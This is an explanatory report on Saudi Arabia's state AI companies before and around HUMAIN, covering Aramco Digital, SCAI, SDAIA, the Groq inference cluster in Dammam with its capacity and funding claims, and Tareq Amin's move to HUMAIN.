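# HUMAIN, Aramco Digital and Saudi Arabia's earlier AI computing projects

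## Saudi state AI companies and projects before HUMAIN

HUMAIN is a Saudi state artificial intelligence company that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched on 12 May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. According to PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), it is meant to be a single operating company that runs and invests in every part of the AI business, from data centres and cloud computing to a large Arabic language model.

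PIF now holds 51% of HUMAIN, and Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, holds 49% (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*). Both shareholders had AI businesses before HUMAIN existed. Aramco used AI in its oil and gas operations and in 2023 set up a subsidiary, Aramco Digital, to sell technology to others. PIF had the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI). The government also had the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which sets policy on data and AI and develops its own systems.

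### Training, inference and how to measure them

Much of what these bodies bought or planned was computing capacity, which AI needs for both training and inference. Training creates a model by passing a huge body of text or other data through software that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its predictions improve. For a large model, this can take weeks on thousands of closely linked chips. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests. Each answer needs far less computing than training did, but the work continues as long as the model is in use, and it grows with the number of users. A country can therefore build a big inference centre without training any model of its own, since the centre can run models that companies elsewhere have trained and released.

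Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that made Nvidia dominant, handle both training and inference, as Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia to be global kingpin of AI grunt work* explained. The US company Groq designed its Language Processing Unit (LPU) for inference alone. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and for each piece the hardware must read the model's stored numbers again. A GPU fetches most of these numbers from separate memory chips, while an LPU keeps them in fast memory on the processor itself. This reduces the waiting, but each LPU has room for only a small part of a large model, so one model may need hundreds of them. The number of LPUs is therefore a poor guide to capacity for readers used to counting GPUs.

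Tokens per second is a better measure. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer word, and a model reads and writes text in tokens. The measure can describe the speed of a single reply or the total output of a data centre, and the two are easy to confuse. A centre that produces a million tokens per second could generate 10,000 replies at once, each at 100 tokens per second. Announcements about Saudi capacity generally give the total.

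### Aramco's industrial AI

Aramco's AI work began in its own fields and plants. In March 2019 the company opened a Fourth Industrial Revolution Center in Dhahran with a unit for AI and machine learning, according to *أرامكو تدخل "هيوماين" بخبرة سبقت طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), a history of the company's AI projects in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah. In the best-documented case, Aramco tested a system at the Fadhili gas plant between October 2024 and April 2025 that used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trying actions and receiving feedback on the results. The plant used 10 to 15% less steam and gas-purifying material and about 5% less energy, and then adopted the system permanently. By late 2025 Aramco had identified 442 uses for AI and put more than 200 into service, Al-Eqtisadiah reported.

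At the Global AI Summit in Riyadh in September 2024, Aramco announced that it had also deployed an AI supercomputer with Nvidia GPUs to analyse drilling plans and geological data and recommend where to place wells. It did not give the machine's size, but its *Annual Report 2025* put its AI computing capacity at over 570 petaflops in 2025, ten times the year before. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, measured here in half-precision arithmetic, a number format common in AI. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of those years, manages about one petaflop in that format, so Aramco had the equivalent of about 60 H100s in 2024 and 600 in 2025. That is useful for an oil company's own models but small for a business that sells computing. HUMAIN plans 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, enough to power well over a million H100s.

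At the same summit, Aramco said it had created its first large language model for industrial use, but it did not say how many employees used it or for what. Artefact's *Nabil Al Nuaim*, a biography of the executive who ran Aramco's digital and IT division, describes a system called Aramco MetaBrain as central to Aramco's generative AI work.

Aramco's venture funds also invested in foreign AI companies. In 2024 they joined a round of about $400 million for the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI and put $15 million into the South Korean chip designer Rebellions. In February 2025 they co-led a $305 million round for the US computing provider Together AI. Al-Eqtisadiah noted that other investors supplied part of the two large rounds, and that owning shares in a company does not automatically give an investor the right to use its technology.

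#### What the $11.3 billion measures

Aramco reported $11.3 billion of "Technology Realized Value" since 2023. Its annual report lists $2.0 billion for 2023, $4.0 billion for 2024 and $5.3 billion for 2025. The company attributed $2.6 billion of the 2025 figure, or 49%, to AI.

These are company figures, though Aramco says a third party verifies them. The annual report defines the measure as the financial benefit, above a business baseline, from Aramco's own technologies once they are in use. The benefit can be higher revenue or avoided capital and operating costs. Avoided costs depend on an estimate of what Aramco would otherwise have spent, so the total is not a measure of profit or cash, as Al-Eqtisadiah also noted. More than half of the 2025 figure comes from technologies unrelated to AI, which include a refining process and a way to recycle drilling fluid.

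Press coverage has blurred the distinction between the value Aramco attributes to AI and the value it attributes to technology as a whole. The headline of Asharq Al-Awsat's *Nasser from Davos* (2026) credited AI with $6 billion of value for Aramco, but the article quoted the chief executive, Amin Nasser, as giving that sum for all technology in 2023 and 2024 and attributing half of it to AI. Arab News's *Aramco's AI drives half of its $5.3bn in technology value* (2026) reported that another executive, Ahmad Al-Khowaiter, repeated the 2025 total in December 2026 and attributed nearly half of it to AI. Because the measure covers technology inside Aramco's own operations, it is decent evidence that the oil company can put AI to industrial use, but it doesn't show whether Aramco Digital could sell AI to anyone else.

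### Aramco Digital and the deals of September 2024

Nasser launched Aramco Digital at a supply-chain forum on 30 January 2023 (Argaam, *Saudi Aramco President launches Aramco Digital*, 2023). That February, Aramco (2023) described it as a new, wholly owned subsidiary. The launch is also dated to 2023 in Artefact's biography of Al Nuaim, described there as the founding leader behind it. Some other accounts date the company to 2022.

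Its purpose from the start was to speed up Aramco's own digital work and to bring in new revenue by selling to other Saudi industries through partnerships and joint ventures. Its budget is unclear. Argaam reported on the day of the speech that Aramco would invest 1.9 billion riyals (about $507 million) over three years, but Al-Eqtisadiah, writing almost four years later, gave the figure as $1.9 billion. One of them has the wrong currency. Argaam's figure seems slightly more reliable because it was reported at the time.

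Aramco Digital's largest computing project was an inference cluster in Dammam with Groq. Most of its other AI plans date from the September 2024 summit, where Tareq Amin, then its chief executive and later head of HUMAIN, presented several partnerships. These plans included Norous, a voice-controlled generative AI model. Data Center Dynamics' *Aramco Digital announces partnerships to boost AI and wireless technologies* said Groq's hardware would help bring Norous to market.

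Aramco signed a memorandum of understanding with Cerebras, a US chipmaker and direct rival of Groq. Such a document records intentions and usually obliges nobody to buy. Aramco said that the two companies would explore collaboration, and mentioned no order, price or delivery date. Other accounts made the deal sound firmer. Cerebras (2024) said that Aramco planned to build, train and deploy large language models on Cerebras's CS-3 computers. Data Center Dynamics reported that Aramco would install CS-3 systems in its cloud business, and *Aramco to buy AI chips from Abu Dhabi fund-backed Cerebras* (Merani, 2024) described the deal as a purchase. A Cerebras executive later told Computer Weekly that Aramco had plans to expand its deal, so the agreement may have led to some business. But the executive gave no number of machines, so the agreement should be counted only as an announcement.

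Aramco signed three more memoranda at the same summit, with the chip companies FuriosaAI, Rebellions and SambaNova. Only the Rebellions memorandum concerned a specific use, the possible installation of its chips in Aramco's data centres. Including Nvidia, Groq and Cerebras, the Aramco group was buying from, building with or talking to six AI chip suppliers within a single year. It seems to have been comparing suppliers rather than following a settled plan for what to build.

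The industrial wireless network progressed further, to the licensing stage. In October 2024 the Saudi telecommunications regulator, CST, granted Aramco Digital a licence for specialised wireless services to connect machines and sensors in sectors such as oil and gas, manufacturing and logistics. The regulator's announcement described what the licence would make possible, with nothing yet in service.

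### SCAI and SDAIA

PIF's wholly owned AI company, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI), was older than Aramco Digital. PIF formed it in June 2021, according to SWF Institute's *SWF-Backed Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence Starts Operations* (2022), and it began work on 17 January 2022, according to Argaam's *Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence launches operations in AI, emerging tech* (2022). PIF's *Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence* describes its task as supplying finished AI products to businesses and consumers, especially in smart cities, energy, health care and financial services.

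By early 2025 SCAI had many partners. The earliest item in its news archive, from September 2022, is an investment in a joint venture with SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, to sell AI products across the Middle East and North Africa. In the same week SCAI signed a memorandum with Tahakom, a Saudi public-safety and traffic technology company, to develop AI infrastructure and supercomputing (SCAI, 2022). The archive's entries for 2024 include a traffic project in Riyadh's financial district in January and the February launches of Sawaher, an analytics platform built with Tahakom and the telecoms operator stc, and SportNative, a product for sports clubs. They also include an agreement in September to commercialise a medical AI system and a joint advertising company in December.

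Sawaher and SportNative are the most likely to have been working products, since SCAI announced them as launches. Much of the rest consists of memoranda and alliances, and the supercomputing plan does not reappear in the archive after 2022. Based on this record, SCAI appears to have sold applications but never owned computers on a large scale. It later became part of HUMAIN.

A royal order created SDAIA, a government authority, in 2019 to lead national policy on data and AI. SDAIA also developed AI, and its main product was ALLaM, the Arabic-first language model that HUMAIN now offers. SDAIA and SCAI were closely linked. SCAI's first chairman, Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, was also president of SDAIA, and the two organizations were still running joint projects in February 2025, when they announced a sports AI competition with the Ministry of Sports.

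### Project Transcendence

In November 2024, Bloomberg's *Saudis Plan $100 Billion AI Powerhouse to Rival UAE's Tech Hub* reported that Saudi Arabia was planning a state-backed AI entity called Project Transcendence, which would eventually invest $50 billion to $100 billion in data centres, start-ups and other infrastructure. The entity would resemble Alat, a PIF manufacturing company that the crown prince chairs, and might eventually include several government bodies. Its starting point might be a separate $5 billion to $10 billion AI hub that PIF was planning with Google. Bloomberg cited unnamed people for these details, and the government did not immediately respond to it.

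Middle East AI News' *Saudi government plans $100 billion AI and data infrastructure group* said the mention of several government bodies might hint that the state would pool its existing AI resources. It added that no official announcement had followed the rumours.

HUMAIN may have grown out of Project Transcendence, but the connection is so far a guess. It is plausible because HUMAIN is a national AI company under PIF, chaired by the crown prince, and was launched six months after the Bloomberg report. Shapiro (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Launches Humain, New State AI Company Ahead of Trump Visit*, wrote that HUMAIN "appears to have evolved" from the project, but offered no document or witness as evidence and credited ChatGPT with help on the research. The Day After AI's *Saudi Arabia Unveils 'Humain' AI Initiative to Drive Vision 2030* called the two "not explicitly linked". PIF mentioned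 neither the project nor a $100 billion budget when it launched HUMAIN, so there is no sound basis for citing that figure as HUMAIN's funding.

### The overlap in early 2025

Even without Project Transcendence, the state had several AI projects it could combine. Aramco was running Nvidia machines for its own engineers, while Aramco Digital was building an inference business with Groq and talking to Groq's competitor. PIF was planning its hub with Google. SDAIA and Tonomus, the technology company of the new city of Neom, also had data-centre projects, according to Shapiro. Work on language models was also spread across these organisations. Aramco had its industrial model, Aramco Digital had Norous, SDAIA had ALLaM, and PIF's plan with Google included more work on Arabic models.

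Some of this was sensible division of labour. Aramco needs a different computer to study rock formations than a company needs to answer requests from paying customers, and a model for oilfield documents can't replace one that works well in Arabic. The duplication was worse in services, where SCAI and Aramco Digital were both looking for industrial customers in Saudi Arabia. When PIF launched HUMAIN, it assigned the company energy, health care, manufacturing and financial services. Three of these sectors had been SCAI's, and the fourth was already on Aramco Digital's list. PIF also gave HUMAIN the job of streamlining "various data center initiatives", which suggests that PIF thought there were too many.

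PIF could transfer SCAI to a sister company by its own decision. Aramco's assets were much harder to transfer because a listed company with outside shareholders must settle terms and a price before it gives up a business. The government holds 81.48% of Aramco directly, and PIF and its companies hold most of the rest. The public owns 2.48%, according to the annual report.

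## The Groq inference cluster in Dammam

Of the AI computing projects that Aramco Digital announced in 2024, only the Groq cluster in Dammam clearly opened. It began in March 2024, when Aramco Digital and Groq signed a memorandum of understanding at LEAP, an annual technology conference in Riyadh. Arab News' *Aramco's tech arm takes the lead as global giants sign deals* (2024) described only a "potential partnership", but Amin said the dream was to build the world's largest "AI Infrastructure as a service" in Saudi Arabia, meaning a centre that rents computing power to customers.

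### From the memorandum to the opening

At the Global AI Summit in September 2024, Aramco Digital and Groq announced that they would build the world's largest inference data centre. According to Groq (2024), customers would buy its computing through nawat, Aramco Digital's online marketplace. The Decoder's *Oil giant builds world's largest AI inference center in Saudi Arabia* reported that Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder and chief executive at the time, expected the centre to be running by the end of the year with 19,000 of Groq's LPU chips and said it might later grow to 200,000. Aramco would pay the cost, which Ross put in the nine figures, or between $100 million and $1 billion.

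Groq wanted cheap energy and land. Saudi Arabia's location also helped, because data can travel between the kingdom and about 4 billion people within a tenth of a second. The company planned to supply 20 to 40% of its on-demand inference from the new centre, according to Middle East AI News' *Groq LPUs ship to Saudi to build world's largest AI infrastructure cluster*.

Groq flew hundreds of racks of hardware to Saudi Arabia in the second half of December, too late for a full opening that year. Groq said in *Saudi Arabia Announces $1.5 Billion Expansion to Fuel AI-powered Economy* (2025) that the cluster came online in eight days that month. This probably refers to installing the machines and switching them on, because Groq elsewhere dates the first customer traffic to February.

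Ross and Amin opened the site on 10 February 2025, at the next LEAP. Middle East AI News reported in *Groq opens EMEA's largest AI compute centre in Saudi Arabia* (2025) that all 19,000 LPUs were running. The chips formed the second region of GroqCloud, Groq's service for using AI models over the internet. Ross and Amin demonstrated ALLaM and speech models in English and Arabic on stage. Amin, who had by then left Aramco Digital, said Saudi Arabia now had the cheapest inference in the world. The first phase had opened about six weeks late with the promised number of chips, which is a good result for a new data centre.

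At the opening, Groq called the cluster only the largest in its region, and Computer Weekly wrote that Aramco and Groq had quietly dropped their ambition to make it the world's largest. Later, in August 2025, Semafor reported that HUMAIN and Groq were calling the site the world's largest AI inference hub, but Semafor gave no capacity figure to support this.

### The $1.5 billion commitment

Groq announced a $1.5 billion commitment on the day of the opening, but accounts differ on whose money it was. Groq said the commitment came from the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and was for "expanded delivery" of its LPU systems. Computer Weekly called it Aramco's pledge, and Middle East AI News called it "combined Aramco and Groq investment".

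The first two versions are compatible, since the state controls Aramco. The third is harder to accept, because Ian Andrew, Groq's chief revenue officer, told Computer Weekly that Aramco's $1.5 billion came on top of what Groq had already spent on the cluster in late 2024. Andrew was in a position to know, so most likely Aramco or its subsidiary made the commitment and Groq's own spending was separate. The money seems to have been for chips and computing, not shares in Groq.

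The amount Aramco actually paid is less clear. In *AI chip startup Groq secures $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia* (2025), Reuters noted that the announcement lacked details on timing or location. In a fuller version of the story, Sophia and Nellis (2025) reported that Groq expected to receive the funds during 2025 to expand the Dammam site and already had the US export licences it needed.

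Later reports suggest slower progress. Groq was trying to raise $300 million to $500 million to fulfil its Saudi contracts, according to Middle East AI News' *Groq seeks $500 million to fulfil Saudi orders*, which relayed a report by The Information. Groq expected about $500 million of revenue from its Saudi business that year, a third of the $1.5 billion commitment. Peddie later wrote in *YANK Groq yanks forecast* that Groq had lowered its forecasts because the contract was delayed and because Saudi Arabia was importing Nvidia and AMD chips.

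Spending in 2025 was therefore probably well below $1.5 billion, but neither company appears to have published a total, and Andrew declined to give one. The $1.5 billion is safe to cite only as a commitment.

### Capacity targets and what Groq delivered

In September 2024 Saudi Gazette reported that the centre was planned to produce 5.28 million tokens per second at the end of that year and 53 million by 2025. For the same project, Groq gave less precise targets of billions of tokens per day by the end of 2024 and hundreds of billions per day by 2025. The two sets of targets do not match, because a centre running all day at 5.28 million tokens per second would produce 456 billion tokens, which already meets Groq's target for 2025. Perhaps Saudi Gazette reported the maximum capacity and Groq described expected use.

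If 19,000 LPUs produced 5.28 million tokens per second, each LPU produced about 278. This assumes that the two figures describe the same phase of the project, which no source states outright. The larger figures fit this assumption well, since the expansion to 200,000 LPUs would produce about 56 million tokens per second at the same rate, close to the 53 million planned for 2025. The rate is only a rough guide because a small model produces tokens faster than a large one on the same hardware.

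| Target, in tokens per second | Deadline | LPUs needed at 278 tokens per second each |
|---|---|---|
| 5.28 million | End of 2024 | 19,000 |
| 25 million | End of March 2025 | About 90,000 |
| 53 million | 2025 | About 190,000 |
| 1 billion | None given | About 3.6 million |

Groq appears to have reached only the first of these targets, and for that one it announced a chip count rather than a measured output.

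The 25 million target needs some care. Middle East AI News applied it to the Saudi centre, but Ross may have meant Groq's whole network. The plan Groq announced with its 2024 fundraising called for 100,000 more LPUs worldwide, according to Computer Weekly, which is close to the 90,000 that 25 million tokens per second would need. Groq seems to have missed the target on either reading. In July 2025, more than three months after the deadline, Groq (2025) said that its global network was serving more than 20 million tokens per second. Dammam supplied only part of that. (If the figure counted traffic and not capacity, the shortfall could be smaller.)

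Andrew's estimate was far higher than any of the dated targets. He told Computer Weekly that the Saudi facility would have "probably over 3.5 million" LPUs during 2025, though he called this a rough calculation. That is almost exactly the number needed for 1 billion tokens per second, which Ross had described as the ultimate goal and which Aramco Digital was to fund. Andrew may have mistakenly dated this long-term goal to 2025.

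The $1.5 billion budget could not have covered 3.5 million LPUs. It comes to about $430 per LPU, including racks, networking and buildings, whereas the first 19,000 cost at least $5,300 each if Ross's nine-figure estimate covered them. Groq's power capacity was also too small. Its entire network had a capacity of 54 megawatts (MW) in August 2026, according to Groq (2026). That would leave about 15 watts for each of 3.5 million chips, far too little for data-centre processors.

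### Foreign customers

Amrik Sangha, a lawyer who advises technology companies building data centres in the Gulf, doubted that the region should serve foreign customers at all. He told Computer Weekly that it could not spare the resources because it was still trying to meet growing demand at home. Gulf countries were so far behind Europe and the US in capacity that they usually ran their own services on data centres abroad.

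In August 2025, six months after the opening, Amin told Semafor that HUMAIN had sold out its existing data centres and those under construction, and that it wanted to expand with Groq to keep up with demand. He said the inference hub had users in more than 130 countries, and that only about 1% of HUMAIN's customers for AI processing were in Saudi Arabia.

So foreign demand was real, but these figures are little evidence of its size. HUMAIN had not disclosed how much capacity it had, and a small data centre can sell out easily. The 1% is the Saudi share of customers, not of computing or revenue, and one large ministry could use more computing than thousands of foreign developers. HUMAIN also may not have found these customers itself. Andrew explained that GroqCloud tends to serve each request from a nearby region, so a developer in Europe or West Asia could use Dammam without choosing Saudi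 Arabia.

Strong foreign demand does not resolve Sangha's worry about scarce capacity. If the hub was full and nearly all its customers were foreign, new Saudi users would have needed more machines or capacity that another customer was using. One of the original reasons for the project would then have been harder to meet: according to Andrew, Saudi government bodies and companies wanted the cluster so that they could use AI without sending their data abroad.

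### How the cluster became HUMAIN's

The cluster opened three months before HUMAIN's launch. In May 2025 Semafor reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that HUMAIN had chosen Groq for its inference work, according to OODA Loop's *Saudi's new AI firm picks US chipmaker Groq for inference*. The choice built on an existing relationship, since HUMAIN's new chief executive, Tareq Amin, had announced the Groq partnership while at Aramco Digital. Groq then announced that it was an official inference provider for HUMAIN, but still described Dammam as a data centre that Groq had opened.

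By the summer, announcements linked the site to HUMAIN instead of Aramco Digital. In July Groq listed HUMAIN as its partner for Saudi capacity. In August HUMAIN announced that it would offer two new OpenAI models on Groq's platform. w.media's *HUMAIN's sovereign data centers and Groq to deliver OpenAI'S new models* (2025) reported that the models would run in HUMAIN's own "sovereign data centers".

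These statements leave it unclear who owned the hardware. At the end of 2024 Groq was shipping it to Aramco Digital, and Ross had said Aramco would pay. But Andrew's remark about Groq's own spending suggests that Groq paid for at least some of the first phase. The $1.5 billion commitment is also ambiguous, because "expanded delivery" could mean selling machines to Aramco or charging it to use machines that Groq kept.

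The best evidence of HUMAIN's role is Groq's July 2025 list of partners, which also included Equinix, DataBank and Bell Canada. Those three companies provide data-centre space for Groq's systems, which suggests that HUMAIN did the same in Saudi Arabia. According to the August announcement, Groq's infrastructure was also inside HUMAIN's buildings. In mid-2025, HUMAIN most likely provided the site and Groq ran the LPUs. Aramco may still have owned the building, the chips or both, and the computing assets it later contributed to HUMAIN could have changed the arrangement again.

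In August 2025 HUMAIN was building its own data centres in Riyadh and Dammam, each with an initial capacity of up to 100 MW, and planned to open them in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025). The Dammam site is separate from the Groq cluster, so a report about HUMAIN's data centre in Dammam could refer to either.

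### Nvidia's deal with Groq and its effect on Dammam

HUMAIN was still giving Groq new work in late 2025. Capacity reported that Groq's systems already powered HUMAIN Chat, an Arabic chatbot, and that the companies planned to do more together in 2026. In October, Groq announced that it would also power HUMAIN One, software that lets office workers operate business systems by voice.

But HUMAIN was placing its biggest orders with companies other than Groq. By November it had a $10 billion agreement with the US chipmaker AMD for 500 MW of computing within five years and a separate agreement with Qualcomm for 200 MW, according to Fortune (2025). The US government had just approved exports of tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

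On 24 December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology for use in its own products, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported. Ross, Groq's president Sunny Madra and other staff left for Nvidia. The deal was reportedly worth around $20 billion, according to Dina's *Groq's $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia* (2026). The licence was non-exclusive, so Groq could still use the technology, and the company said GroqCloud would continue without interruption.

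The LPUs in Dammam could therefore keep running, but the deal changed where any new ones would come from. In March 2026 Nvidia launched the Groq 3 LPU, which it sells in racks of 256 to work alongside its GPUs. Groq is now adding these racks to GroqCloud (Deutscher, 2026) and has become mainly a cloud company. When it raised $650 million in June 2026, it said it would use the money to fit out its existing data centres with its latest technology, including Nvidia's new system (Groq, 2026). If Dammam gets newer LPUs, they will probably come from Nvidia, which also sells to HUMAIN directly, so HUMAIN has less need of Groq.

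The Dammam cluster was probably still running in mid-2026, though the evidence is indirect. In its June and August funding announcements, Groq listed the Middle East among the regions where it operated 13 data centres, but neither announcement names Dammam or HUMAIN. An undated answer on Groq's user forum lists Saudi Arabia as a location.

There is no good evidence that the site has grown. Groq and its Saudi partners do not seem to have announced more working LPUs than the 19,000 of February 2025. Groq's total of 54 MW (57 MW in Deutscher's account) averages about 4 MW per data centre, so a very large expansion in Dammam is unlikely. Groq plans to exceed 200 MW worldwide in 2027 but has not said how much of that will be in Saudi Arabia.

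Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that by September 2026 HUMAIN was also using AMD GPUs to serve customers in Saudi Arabia, for both training and inference, and that HUMAIN, AMD and the network-equipment maker Cisco planned to add up to 250 MW from 2027. In October HUMAIN expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 MW, including 50 MW for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The planned 84 MW alone exceeds the capacity of Groq's entire network in August.

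## Tareq Amin's move to HUMAIN, and Aramco Digital after he left

Tareq Amin, a Jordanian-American engineer, made his career in mobile networks before he promoted the Groq cluster, first for Aramco Digital and then for HUMAIN. He worked for T-Mobile, Huawei and the Indian operator Reliance Jio, according to his Milken Institute biography. He then joined the Japanese internet group Rakuten, where he ran Rakuten Mobile, a phone network, and Rakuten Symphony, which sells network technology to other operators. He left suddenly in August 2023.

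### From private networks to AI computing

Amin became chief executive of Aramco Digital in October 2023. LEAP's *Tareq Amin*, a conference biography from that period, describes his job broadly as selling industrial products based on cloud computing, AI, connectivity and sustainability platforms. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin joins Aramco Digital as CEO* instead predicted a heavy focus on private 5G, wireless networks that serve a single company or site, such as a refinery. Aramco had already signed a non-binding memorandum with Samsung to develop such networks in Saudi Arabia. TelecomTV also relayed a report that Aramco would spend $1.9 billion on digital technology over three years, so the disputed budget was already being reported in dollars in 2023.

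Amin announced the Groq partnership five months after taking the job, and by the September 2024 summit most of his new projects were about AI. The network business also continued. In May 2024, according to the business school IMD, Aramco agreed to work with Qualcomm on industrial 4G and 5G. On 6 June the regulator CST announced that Aramco Digital had qualified for the wireless licence it received that October. Amin seems to have added AI computing to the original plan and then given it most of the publicity.

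Amin attributes his move to Aramco's trouble buying AI computing. On the *All-In* podcast, he said that the purchase had taken nine months, which convinced him that Saudi Arabia lacked a supplier, and that HUMAIN grew out of a later meeting with the crown prince. This account comes from Summify's *Inside Saudi Arabia's AI Ambition*, a machine-made summary that misspells HUMAIN and Groq, so the details need checking against the recording.

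### When he moved

HUMAIN named Amin chief executive when it launched. Bridgemena's *Tareq Amin Appointed CEO of "Humain" to Boost Saudi Arabia's AI Leadership* (2025) reported the appointment on 13 May, the day after the launch. Amin's official biography also dates it to May 2025.

Amin had left Aramco Digital months before he moved to HUMAIN. He was still Aramco Digital's chief executive on 12 September 2024, when AIwire (2024) quoted him on the Groq data centre. By around early January 2025, Middle East AI News was calling him the "former Aramco Digital CEO", and it described him the same way when the Groq cluster opened in February.

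Two later pages date the move to December 2024. Fierce Network's *Humain plugs in to 'remarkable,' plentiful power for AI advantage*, from early 2026, reported that he joined HUMAIN as chief executive that month. Stackforce's *Tareq Amin*, an aggregator page that appears to copy his online CV, lists his Aramco Digital job as ending and his HUMAIN job as starting that month. The two pages may not be independent, since Fierce Network could have used the same CV. Fierce Network's article is also unreliable on HUMAIN's early history, because it dates the company's launch to August.

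Good evidence indicates that Amin had left Aramco Digital by early January 2025, most likely in December. He was probably working on the future HUMAIN from then on, though he did not hold his HUMAIN title publicly until May. The Stackforce page dates the title to May 2025 in the biography and December 2024 in the list of jobs, which would make sense if he later backdated it to cover the preparation. It's not clear who employed him that winter, or whether HUMAIN already existed as a legal company. If he was already preparing HUMAIN when he opened the Groq cluster, it is less surprising that HUMAIN chose Groq for inference in its first month.

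### The sales pitch he brought with him

Amin promoted HUMAIN with an argument first made for the Dammam cluster. In September 2024, Groq hoped the site would become a hub for companies running AI across the Middle East, Africa and India, and was counting on cheap energy and available land, according to The Star's *Chip startup Groq backs Saudi AI ambitions* (2024). Semafor's *Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN sharpens AI playbook* (2025) reported that Amin, at HUMAIN, offered "abundant land, cheap and reliable energy, and strong connectivity". In a 2026 speech, he described the kingdom as a future exporter of computing and tokens, according to Zawya's *HUMAIN CEO says AI success depends on execution* (2026).

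HUMAIN also kept the idea of an online shop like nawat. It now wants to run a marketplace for AI models, where customers pay to send requests to models it hosts.

The claim about cheap power has become more specific, but it is hard to check. Amin said in early 2026 that Saudi Arabia had more than 15 gigawatts available at "the right price", and that this cut the total cost of owning AI infrastructure by 20 to 30%. Fierce Network gave no baseline for the comparison. The saving looks high if it comes from electricity alone. Amin has put the cost of building a data centre at $11 million to $12 million per megawatt. If electricity cost 7 US cents per kilowatt-hour, to take an illustrative price, supplying one megawatt continuously for ten years would cost about $6 million. Halving that price would save about 17% of the combined building and electricity costs. The percentage would be smaller if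 the total included the chips, which usually cost more than the building. Cheap land and government help may account for some of the rest. Amin said that 16 government bodies took less than six weeks to find 211 plots with access to more than 14 gigawatts.

By September 2026, Amin was presenting customers rather than power as the limit on HUMAIN's growth. In an interview with Martin (2026), *The 'Switzerland' of AI*, he said he was not worried about land or the electricity grid but wanted to match construction to signed sales, because lenders ask who will buy the computing. He also said HUMAIN still sold all its capacity before deploying it.

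### What is new at HUMAIN

The biggest change is how Amin plans to raise the money. Aramco Digital had a rich parent, Aramco, which was to fund the Groq project. At Amin's price per megawatt, HUMAIN's planned 3 gigawatts would cost $33 billion to $36 billion, apparently before chips. He wants outside investors and lenders to provide 70% and shareholders 30%, so the shareholders would still have to find about $10 billion. He told Martin that he was getting close to this ratio but had not reached it.

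HUMAIN also builds data centres to order for large cloud companies, which bring their own GPUs. Part of its business is therefore renting out facilities, whereas the Dammam project focused on selling inference.

Amin also plans to list HUMAIN on the stock market, which he does not seem to have proposed for Aramco Digital. In October 2025 he told the news channel Asharq that HUMAIN planned to list in both Saudi Arabia and New York within four years, according to Arab News' *Aramco agrees to take minority stake in PIF-backed AI firm Humain*. In September 2026 he advertised for people to prepare the listing, which he now wants by 2029. Martin (2026), in *HUMAIN prepares to go public*, connected this to PIF, which is short of cash and has been pressing the companies it created to rely less on state money. Hiring a team is an early step, and the date is only Amin's target.

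HUMAIN also invests in other AI companies. It put $3 billion into Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026, and Amin planned a venture fund that might exceed $10 billion, according to Semafor's *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*. The fund would back companies that commit to using Saudi data centres. That could bring in customers, but sales to companies HUMAIN has funded would be weaker evidence that Saudi computing is competitive.

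Amin's views on AI models have changed quickly. In late 2025 he said in Fast Company Middle East's *Tareq Amin is building HUMAIN* that independence came from "owning our architecture, our models, and our vision". By September 2026 he was relying on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to guarantee Saudi independence in the short term. He said HUMAIN had used about 4,000 GPUs to create ALLaM, while OpenAI had hundreds of thousands, and that HUMAIN needed more experienced researchers. The change seems realistic, though it makes HUMAIN more dependent on what foreign developers choose to release.

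He wants HUMAIN to be a "Switzerland" for these models, neutral between the US and China, but that neutrality does not extend to hardware. According to Bloomberg Government's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025), Amin, a former Huawei vice president, promised in October 2025 that HUMAIN would never buy Huawei equipment, one of several guarantees it gave the US government to obtain advanced chips. Chinese software is apparently acceptable, since HUMAIN has built a platform on M3, an open model from the Chinese developer MiniMax.

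### Who else moved

No reliable source seems to name anyone besides Amin who went from Aramco Digital to HUMAIN. TelecomTV's *Telecom vets join Tareq Amin at Saudi's new AI venture* introduced four of HUMAIN's first executives in 2025, and its account of their careers does not mention Aramco Digital:

- George Nazi, president of applications, came from SCAI.
- Yaser Al-Onaizan, deputy chief executive and head of data and models, had led work on language models at the National Center for AI, part of SDAIA.
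- Khalid Alodhaibi, head of technology, had also worked at the National Center for AI.
- Jeff Thomas, head of data centres, had founded Ark Data Centres.

Amin brought the Groq relationship, while much of the early management came from the PIF and SDAIA side. George Nazi has since left his operating role, according to People Matters' *George Nazi steps down as CEO of SCAI*. More Aramco Digital staff may have moved to HUMAIN later, because Aramco promised in October 2025 to contribute talent along with its AI assets.

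### Aramco Digital turns to industry

It is unclear who ran Aramco Digital immediately after Amin left. His known successor is Nabil Al Nuaim, who had led the subsidiary's launch. Artefact described Al Nuaim's appointment as recent in a biography from about November 2025, so the job may have been vacant or filled temporarily for much of that year.

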